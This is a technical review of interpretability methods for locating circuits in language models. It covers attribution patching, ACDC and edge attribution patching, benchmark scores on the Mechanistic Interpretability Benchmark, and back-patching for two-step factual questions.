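The researchers compared search methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. Each method first estimates every component's effect. They then patch the components one at a time, from the highest estimate down, until they have patched all of the true top K. A perfect ordering would need exactly K passes.

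This measure penalises false negatives much more than false positives. Suppose computing the estimates takes four passes, and nine of the true top ten components are among the first 12 on the list, but the tenth is at position 900. Finding nine takes 16 passes, while finding all ten takes 904. Each unimportant component near the top of the list adds only one pass. The researchers therefore also reported how many passes it took to find 90% of the top components, which showed that the false negatives left by AtP* were a small minority.

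They compared attribution patching with exact patching in random order and with several ways of patching groups. The block method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group, and then tests individual components in the groups with the largest effects. A hierarchical version splits the groups repeatedly. If only one of 5.2 million neurons had an effect, three-way splits would find it in about 42 passes. Real searches are harder because many neurons have some effect, and opposite effects in one group can cancel. In subset sampling, each run patches a random selection of components, and the researcher compares the runs that patch a given component with those that don't.

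All the group methods beat exact patching in random order, and attribution patching beat all the group methods. AtP* found some components that attribution patching missed. Both methods were only somewhat less efficient on random text, where no specific circuit separates the two prompts, which suggests that their success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the attention correction without GradDrop for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. GradDrop addresses cancellation, which tends to depend on the specific prompts, so averaging over many pairs already reduces the problem. They suggest exact patching for whole layers or windows of layers, where the linear approximation is less reliable.

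Their tests measured how well each method ranked components, not how accurately it estimated the size of each component's effect. AtP* also performed notably worse on the set of name prompts when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising), and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. The results therefore support using AtP* for noising more strongly than for denoising.

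### A statistical bound on missed components

Exact patching of the top K components removes false positives but does not test lower-ranked components. Kramár and colleagues used subset sampling to bound how large a missed effect could be.

Each run patches every component independently with a small probability p, which they set to 0.01 or 0.03, and records the change in the metric. For component n, the estimated effect is

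Î(n) = average change in runs that patch n − average change in runs that do not

If effects simply add up, the other components contribute equally to both averages and cancel out, so every run provides some evidence about all the components. With many prompt pairs, each run can also use a different pair, while attribution patching has to process every pair separately.

To check a threshold θ, the researchers start from the assumption that a component outside the top K has an effect of at least θ, and test whether the data contradict it. The test statistic is

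t = (θ − |Î(n)|) / standard error of Î(n)

A large t makes an effect of size θ unlikely. The researchers require every remaining component to pass, and report the smallest θ at which all of them do. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because they would miss a component's large effect only if that component's own test gave the wrong result.

Suppose each of 10,000 runs patches a given component with probability 0.01, so about 100 runs patch it. If the change in the metric has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, the standard error is about 0.05. With an estimated effect of 0.02, the true effect is below about 0.14 with 99% confidence. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the bound to about 0.08.

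The guarantee depends on additivity, the assumption that patching a set of components has the same effect as patching each one alone and adding up the results. Kramár and colleagues calculated what happens when pairs of components interact. If σ(n, m) is the extra effect of patching n and m together, the expected value of the estimate is

E[Î(n)] = I(n) + p × Σ σ(n, m)

where the sum runs over every other component m. Suppose the true effect is 0.15, p is 0.01, and the interactions sum to −10. The estimate then settles at 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. More runs reduce the random error but not this bias, so the bound can fall below the true effect while the stated confidence stays at 99%. A smaller p reduces the bias, but then fewer runs include each component.

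In Pythia-12B, the researchers applied the bound to components outside the top 1,024. In one test, it identified the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where no large component was missing, the bound kept falling as they added runs. Even a correct bound covers only the effect of patching a component alone in the clean run, so it doesn't rule out a backup head that has no effect until another head fails.

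### Later corrections to the estimates

Several later methods try to reduce the error of attribution patching in general, rather than in two specific cases. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change in activation, g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

Î = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

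A second backward pass computes Hδ without constructing the whole matrix H. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and recompute both derivatives at each step.

The saturated-attention example shows why the steps matter. The true effect was −2.87, and the ordinary estimate was −0.03. Adding the second-order term once gives only −0.18, because the curve's second derivative is also close to zero at the starting point, while five steps give −2.98.

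They compared this method with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a variant of integrated gradients to score edges. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
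|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

A single step made the estimates much worse in Pythia-410M, and no method removed most of the error on the factual prompts. For those prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced a token with a random one, which may have changed the activations too much for these approximations to be accurate.

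They trace most of the error to how later layers respond rather than to nonlinearity in the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the name circuit, 27th by size of effect, while exact patching ranked it 7th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

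However, each component needs its own second-order calculation, which Zhang and Wang count as one forward and two backward passes. Their score for flagging unreliable estimates requires the same calculation. Patching a component takes one forward pass, so for a single head, measuring the exact effect takes less compute than correcting the estimate.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) take this approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the other components. They use the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

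With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B the reduction was 14–18%, although the patches covered only 1% of the neurons. The sample had to include components with small estimates, because using the median error of only those with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

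Zhang and colleagues also learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. This cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither these corrections nor a single shared one clearly helped identify the top ten components. The shared correction adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, which leaves their signed order unchanged, so it improves the estimated sizes more than it helps find missed components.

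Zhang and colleagues describe another alternative, relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with different propagation coefficients. Zhang and Wang report that it makes the circuits researchers find more faithful, but they did not include it in their comparison of errors.

The accuracy of the plain estimate still depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in two robot-control models. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but exact patching gave a negative effect. These patches covered whole layers, where Nanda had expected the approximation to be weak.

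### Whether neurons are the right unit

A sweep that scores every neuron correctly can still explain little if single neurons don't correspond to anything meaningful. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, when many researchers thought networks stored concepts in superposition, with each concept spread over many neurons that were also shared by unrelated concepts.

Researchers usually responded by searching over learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any token. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Anthropic (2025) took this approach, first identifying features and then tracing how they interact.

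Sweeping over an autoencoder's learned features can take fewer patches than sweeping over neurons. An autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has neurons, but patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect, so those features can be skipped. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons, which would cut the number of patches by a factor of 20 to 50. However, the autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a feature's score may not fully reflect the original model.

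Work from 2026 has revived interest in neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through them. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. A patch that changes the sign of an activation could therefore mix two jobs in one score.

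In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but both answers contain the token "John", which the neuron adds in each case. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

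A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Researchers still disagree about how many neurons matter on each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that few were needed. They tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

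inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be sparser in relative terms while leaving a researcher with many more neurons to explain.

Facts are particularly hard to locate by patching one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent related concepts. Each of these neurons may be easy to interpret and still score close to zero when patched alone.

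## Searching every connection in GPT-2 small

Even accurate scores for every head and neuron would not show which components pass information to which. Wang and colleagues worked this out for the name task by choosing receivers by hand, one group at a time. Later researchers automated the search to cover every edge. They often check the results against circuits found by hand. In GPT-2 small, the name task is the most common test, followed by greater-than.

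### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid completion, so they measured the behaviour with

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

where YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit number y. The score runs from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts, with 120 different nouns in place of "war", GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

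The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. Almost every end year is valid when the start year is 1701, so taking the activation of a component that depends on the start year from the corrupted run and patching it into the clean run raises the probability of years that are too early.

Hanna and colleagues applied path patching backwards from the output and included MLPs, which the name-task search had left out. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend from the last token to the start year and copy it forward. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above it, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 of them. Two of the six heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are the induction heads of the name circuit. That fits the prompt, because an induction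 head at the second "17" would attend to the token after the first "17", which is the start year.

When the circuit's paths received the real prompt and everything else received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. Swapping the two prompts gave a difference of −36.6%.

### Counting the edges

GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders: the input embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each receiver has a direct edge from every earlier sender.

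A head in layer l, counting from 0, reads from the embeddings and from the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13l senders. Each layer has 12 heads with separate query, key and value inputs, or 36 inputs in total. Summing over the 12 layers,

edges into heads = Σ 36 × (1 + 13l) = 36 × 870 = 31,320

An MLP also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer:

edges into MLPs = Σ (13 + 13l) = 13 × 78 = 1,014

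The final output reads from all 157 senders, so the total is

31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491

An exact sweep takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair, or about 3.2 million passes for 100 pairs. The example prompt has 12 tokens, so testing each edge separately at each position raises the count to 389,892 edges per pair, or about 39 million passes for 100 pairs. Skipping the first seven tokens, which are the same in both prompts, leaves 162,455 edges per pair. Splitting by position also adds connections inside each head from one token to another, and their number grows with the square of the prompt length.

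### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole model and removes edges:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Visit the receivers in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each sender that feeds the receiver, overwrite the value on that edge with its corrupted value. Keep all earlier removals in place.
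4. If the output moves away from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue from the reduced graph until every edge has had its turn.

With G for the full model, H for the current circuit and H′ for the circuit without the edge, the rule is to remove the edge if

D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ

where D is usually the KL divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over prompts. On the name task, a run took eight minutes on one A100 GPU when the developers merged each head's query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

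Each test starts from the reduced graph, so the result depends on the visiting order, the threshold and the metric. Suppose a receiver has three senders, and removing each one lowers the correct token's logit by 0.4. Let D be the square of the total drop, which is roughly how KL divergence behaves for small changes. With τ = 0.5, removing the first sender raises D from 0 to 0.16, and removing the second raises it by 0.48, to 0.64, so ACDC removes both. Removing the third would raise D by 0.80, to 1.44, so ACDC keeps it only because it was visited last, even though all three senders have the same effect on the logit.

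Setting τ = 0.1 would keep all three, and τ = 1 would remove them all. If D were the drop itself, as with logit difference, each removal would increase D by 0.4 in any order, and τ = 0.5 would remove all three because the threshold limits the damage at each step, not the total.

On an induction task in a two-layer model, ACDC gave better results when it visited the heads within a layer in increasing order of their index, although the index is an arbitrary label. The visiting order also determines which of two redundant components ACDC keeps.

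The choice of metric can make ACDC miss a whole class of heads. If the aim is to keep the logit difference high, removing a head that works against the right answer counts as an improvement, so ACDC always removes it. With this metric, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold (τ = 0.00398), where it kept 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference was unstable, because the same edge could pass or fail depending on whether the circuit was above or below the target.

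### What ACDC recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges with τ = 0.01585 and probability difference as the metric. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three-quarters of them. Some of the missing edges may not matter, since the developers had to reconstruct the circuit's edge list by connecting whole groups of components.

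The 68-edge result comes from one threshold. To compare methods over all thresholds, the developers plotted the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, and measured the area under the curve. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. The developers joined the points in the least favourable way, which lowers the scores. The table compares ACDC with subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

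| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | Subnetwork probing, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The task metric for greater-than is probability difference, so the 68-edge run used the setting in which ACDC did worst overall.

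The values used to overwrite activations mattered as much as the metric. For two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, but scored 0.679 and 0.200 with values from other inputs. On the name task, however, zeros lowered the KL score from 0.869 to 0.539.

In its main run on the name task, which used 50 prompts from a single template, ACDC found nine heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit. It missed the other 17, including both negative name movers.

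The docstring results raise doubts about using hand-found circuits as the standard. ACDC kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges, close to the 37 in the hand-found circuit. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48, but it was −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the hand-found one, so both gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one on average. When ACDC used logit difference as its metric, it kept 98 edges, and the resulting circuit had an average logit difference of 0.32.

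### Scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the edge-by-edge tests with edge attribution patching (EAP). It uses the same linear approximation as attribution patching for components, but takes the gradient at the receiver's input:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Taking the gradient at one receiver leaves out the sender's effects through other receivers.

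Three passes are enough, as with components. They give an activation difference for each of the 157 senders and a gradient for each of the 445 receiver inputs (432 for heads, 12 for MLPs and one for the output). Each edge's score is the product of its sender's difference and its receiver input's gradient, summed over token positions. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

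EAP agreed with the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence agreed better on the third. EAP also needs far less compute, though the gap is smaller than Syed and colleagues suggest. ACDC tests each edge once, so its compute grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as they describe.

EAP succeeded even though its scores did not closely match those from exact patching. On the docstring task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and were about twice as large on average. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone.

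EAP cannot use KL divergence from the clean output as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero, which makes every EAP score zero.

### Overlap does not guarantee faithfulness

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem of flat gradients by averaging over several inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to edges. With e and e′ for the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts,

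score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

The sum runs over k from 1 to m, and m = 1 gives ordinary EAP. They used m = 5, which takes only about five times as long as ordinary EAP because all the edges share the same five blended inputs. The method also works with KL divergence, since the gradient is not zero on a blended input. A simpler version that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of their six tasks.

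They also changed how they build a circuit from the scores. Taking the top k edges can include a component whose output isn't used by anything else in the circuit, so their greedy procedure starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit.

They then measured each circuit's faithfulness, the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers on its own. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On greater-than, EAP-IG's small circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's. On the name task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

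A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. In the name task, the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. Overlap gives equal weight to every component, but losing one essential edge can cut off everything that depends on it.

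The same problem arises when researchers compare circuits for different tasks. The circuits for completing "Tirana, the capital of" and for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other", had a component overlap of 0.58 (components in both circuits divided by components in either). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference.

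### Scores on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, made faithfulness the main standard, replacing agreement with hand-found circuits. It covers the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, but not greater-than, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. MIB measures faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. Faithfulness is again the share of the clean-to-corrupted gap that the circuit recovers, here in average logit difference. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that does the task better than the full model raises CPR but worsens CMD.

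*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The table gives CMD first and CPR second for the three settings that all of the listed methods attempted. The first Qwen-2.5 column covers the name task, and the second covers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
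|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
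| Whole paths (IPE) | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

The two numbers in a cell can't always describe the same circuits, since a set of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. Ranking edges by signed score favours edges that help the task, which raises CPR, while ranking by absolute score also keeps edges that hurt it, which lowers CMD.

Exact edge patching did far worse than EAP-IG on the name task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 versus 0.02 or less. Measuring each edge's separate effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because the edges outside the circuit are all corrupted together.

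Mondorf, Wang and colleagues introduced the hybrid ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. It averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Edge pruning takes a lot of compute on large models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used 32 H100 GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model. The "improved edge selection" entry starts from EAP-IG scores, discards edges whose scores change sign when the researchers resample the prompts, and reserves a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help the task.

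No method scored best in every case. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG. On multiple choice in the same model, improved edge selection scored 0.45 and EAP scored 0.09.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. Arora and colleagues replaced the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with the propagation coefficients of relevance patching, and report that this works well for edges in Llama-3.1. *IBCircuit* (2026) did better than earlier methods at recovering the components of the name circuit but worse than ACDC on greater-than. Tan (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on models with known circuits to predict the circuits of other models. Its median area under the curve for edges was 0.946 on 16 held-out cases.

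*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components instead of one component at a time. It learns which sets have the largest joint effect when patched, starting with large sets and shrinking them. During a patch, it can hold some later components at their clean values so that they cannot compensate for the patch. On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run had a better CMD than the released circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. The Matryoshka circuits considerably outperformed the full model on the name task in GPT-2 small. JuntaLearner ranks whole components, so its results are not directly comparable with the edge scores in the table.

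Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's summary scores, CPR and CMD, for giving the range from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. They propose giving small circuits more weight and measuring how much patching the circuit itself reduces the model's performance on the original task and on other tasks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises a related problem. Even if a search produces a good circuit, researchers need a score that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

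### Separating token positions

Most automated searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this causes. If an edge scores +100 at one token and −100 at another, the scores cancel and the edge looks unimportant. An edge that scores 2 at a single token also ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens, because the second edge's scores add up to 3.

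They measured both errors on the name task in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores at different positions from cancelling changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%. To measure the second error, they ranked edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total. This changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

PEAP scores each edge separately at each position, as well as the connections that carry information between positions inside a head. To estimate the effect of an earlier token's key, for example, it recomputes the head's attention with the corrupted key and multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient at that output. Recomputing the softmax also avoids the error that saturated attention causes in ordinary attribution patching.

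On greater-than, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP's but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every token. The smaller circuit is also more informative. For example, the ACDC run on the docstring task left out positions to save time, so its output could not show that one head does different jobs at two tokens.

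Greater-than prompts all have the same length, so position 8 always holds the start year. For prompts that vary in length, Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and average over prompts. Labels written by a language model gave circuits about as faithful as human labels did. However, an edge still gets a single score for a span of several tokens, so effects within the span can cancel.

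### Scoring whole paths

IPE, the search by Brunello and colleagues, scores complete paths instead of edges. For a path that starts at a and continues through b and c, it computes the change that each component passes on:

Δa = a(x′ₐ) − a(xₐ)

Δb = b(x_b + Δa) − b(x_b)

Δc = c(x_c + Δb) − c(x_c)

Here x is a component's input on the clean prompt and x′ is its input on the corrupted one. Each component receives its normal input plus only the change from the previous step, and the final change goes straight to the output.

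Testing every path is impossible even in GPT-2 small. At each attention layer a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, and at each MLP it can go through or around. That gives (13 × 2)¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion, without counting queries, keys and values separately. IPE therefore builds paths backwards from the output and extends a path only if its score exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never matters more than the part of it already tested. The assumption can fail if two extensions of the same partial path have large but opposite effects that mostly cancel when combined.

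IPE was among the best methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random edges. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the search found too few edges in the larger model, which has many more paths, and that a lower threshold might help. MIB accepts scores for components and edges but not for whole paths, so they gave each edge the sum of its paths' scores. This discards the distinction between paths that IPE was designed to capture.

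## Copying between layers to correct two-step answers

Copying a state into a different layer can test whether a model would have answered correctly if it had worked out some information earlier. Researchers have often done this with two-step factual questions, in which the model must work out one fact before looking up another. These experiments can try hundreds or thousands of layer pairs on each question and count the question as corrected if any pair works, which makes the results harder to interpret than those of a single fixed patch.

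### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, described a general form of patching in which the researcher chooses the source and the target separately. With h for the residual stream at one position and layer, the patch is

h(target prompt, position i*, layer ℓ*) ← f( h(source prompt, position i, layer ℓ) )

The function f can convert a state for use in a different model. Within one model, researchers usually leave the state unchanged, and the operation is then an ordinary patch if ℓ* = ℓ.

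Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly use the method to put a state's contents into words. Their target prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder "x". They replace the state at "x" with the state they want to interpret, and the model then writes a description. They tried this in Vicuna 13B, a language model with 40 layers, using states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With states from the first three layers, the model described a country. With states from the next two, it described a royal title, and with the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself.

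They also tried to correct the model's answers to two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The state at the last token should encode the company, Microsoft. They copied it to the end of "The current CEO of" and blocked attention between the two halves of the question. They tested 46 questions whose steps Vicuna could answer separately. For 50% of them, at least one pair of source and target layers produced the right answer within 20 tokens. Accuracy was 19.57% without the patch and 35.71% when the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

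The comparison gives the patch an advantage because it could try 1,600 layer pairs for each question, while the other two methods had one attempt. The step-by-step answers also had to fit into 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, partly because they used their knowledge of where each question splits into two steps.

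### Sending a late state back to an early layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon, the intermediate answer, and then recall Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could read out each name. When they could decode the intermediate answer at "Imagine", it usually appeared in the early layers, while the final answer appeared later, at "is". In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it did not. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

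Biran and colleagues proposed that a model sometimes works out the intermediate answer so late that the remaining layers don't hold the second fact. The early layers may hold it, because models use them to recall the first fact. To test this, they run a question once and record the state at one position in a later layer. They then run the question again, overwrite the same position in an earlier layer with the recorded state, and let the model generate an answer. This method, which they call back-patching, gives the model extra processing without new weights.

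They built a set of 82,020 questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed those it could answer by a shortcut, such as giving "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they sampled questions where the model answered each step correctly but got the combined question wrong. They back-patched either the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") or the last token of the prompt ("is"), and counted a question as corrected if any layer pair produced the right answer.

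| Model | Layers | Later-to-earlier pairs | Failed questions | Corrected at first entity | Corrected at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

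A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 ways to copy from a later layer to an earlier one, so an 80-layer model has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 for each position and question. Trying them all on the 595 failed questions takes about 1.9 million patched runs per position. The 3,160 pairs are far fewer than the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, but a question counts as corrected if just one pair succeeds.

Biran and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on questions that the models had already answered correctly. They used the same rule, so the figure means that at least one pair left each answer correct, but it doesn't show how many correct answers a particular pair would break. They did not report a control with states from unrelated questions or test a fixed pair on new questions. They describe back-patching as a method of analysis, not a practical way to answer questions, because only some patches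 work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

### Why one success in 3,160 is weak evidence

Suppose that back-patching has no systematic benefit, but each pair happens to produce the right answer 0.1% of the time. This could happen if the right answer was already a close second choice, so that almost any disturbance might bring it to the top. If the pairs succeed independently, the chance of at least one success among n pairs is

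1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each pair of layers had an independent 0.1% chance of correcting an answer, at least one of 3,160 pairs would correct it about 96% of the time. For the 496 pairs of a 32-layer model, the figure is about 39%. A single pair chosen in advance would correct only 0.1% of questions, which is on average fewer than one of the 595. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher chooses the pair before or after seeing the answers.

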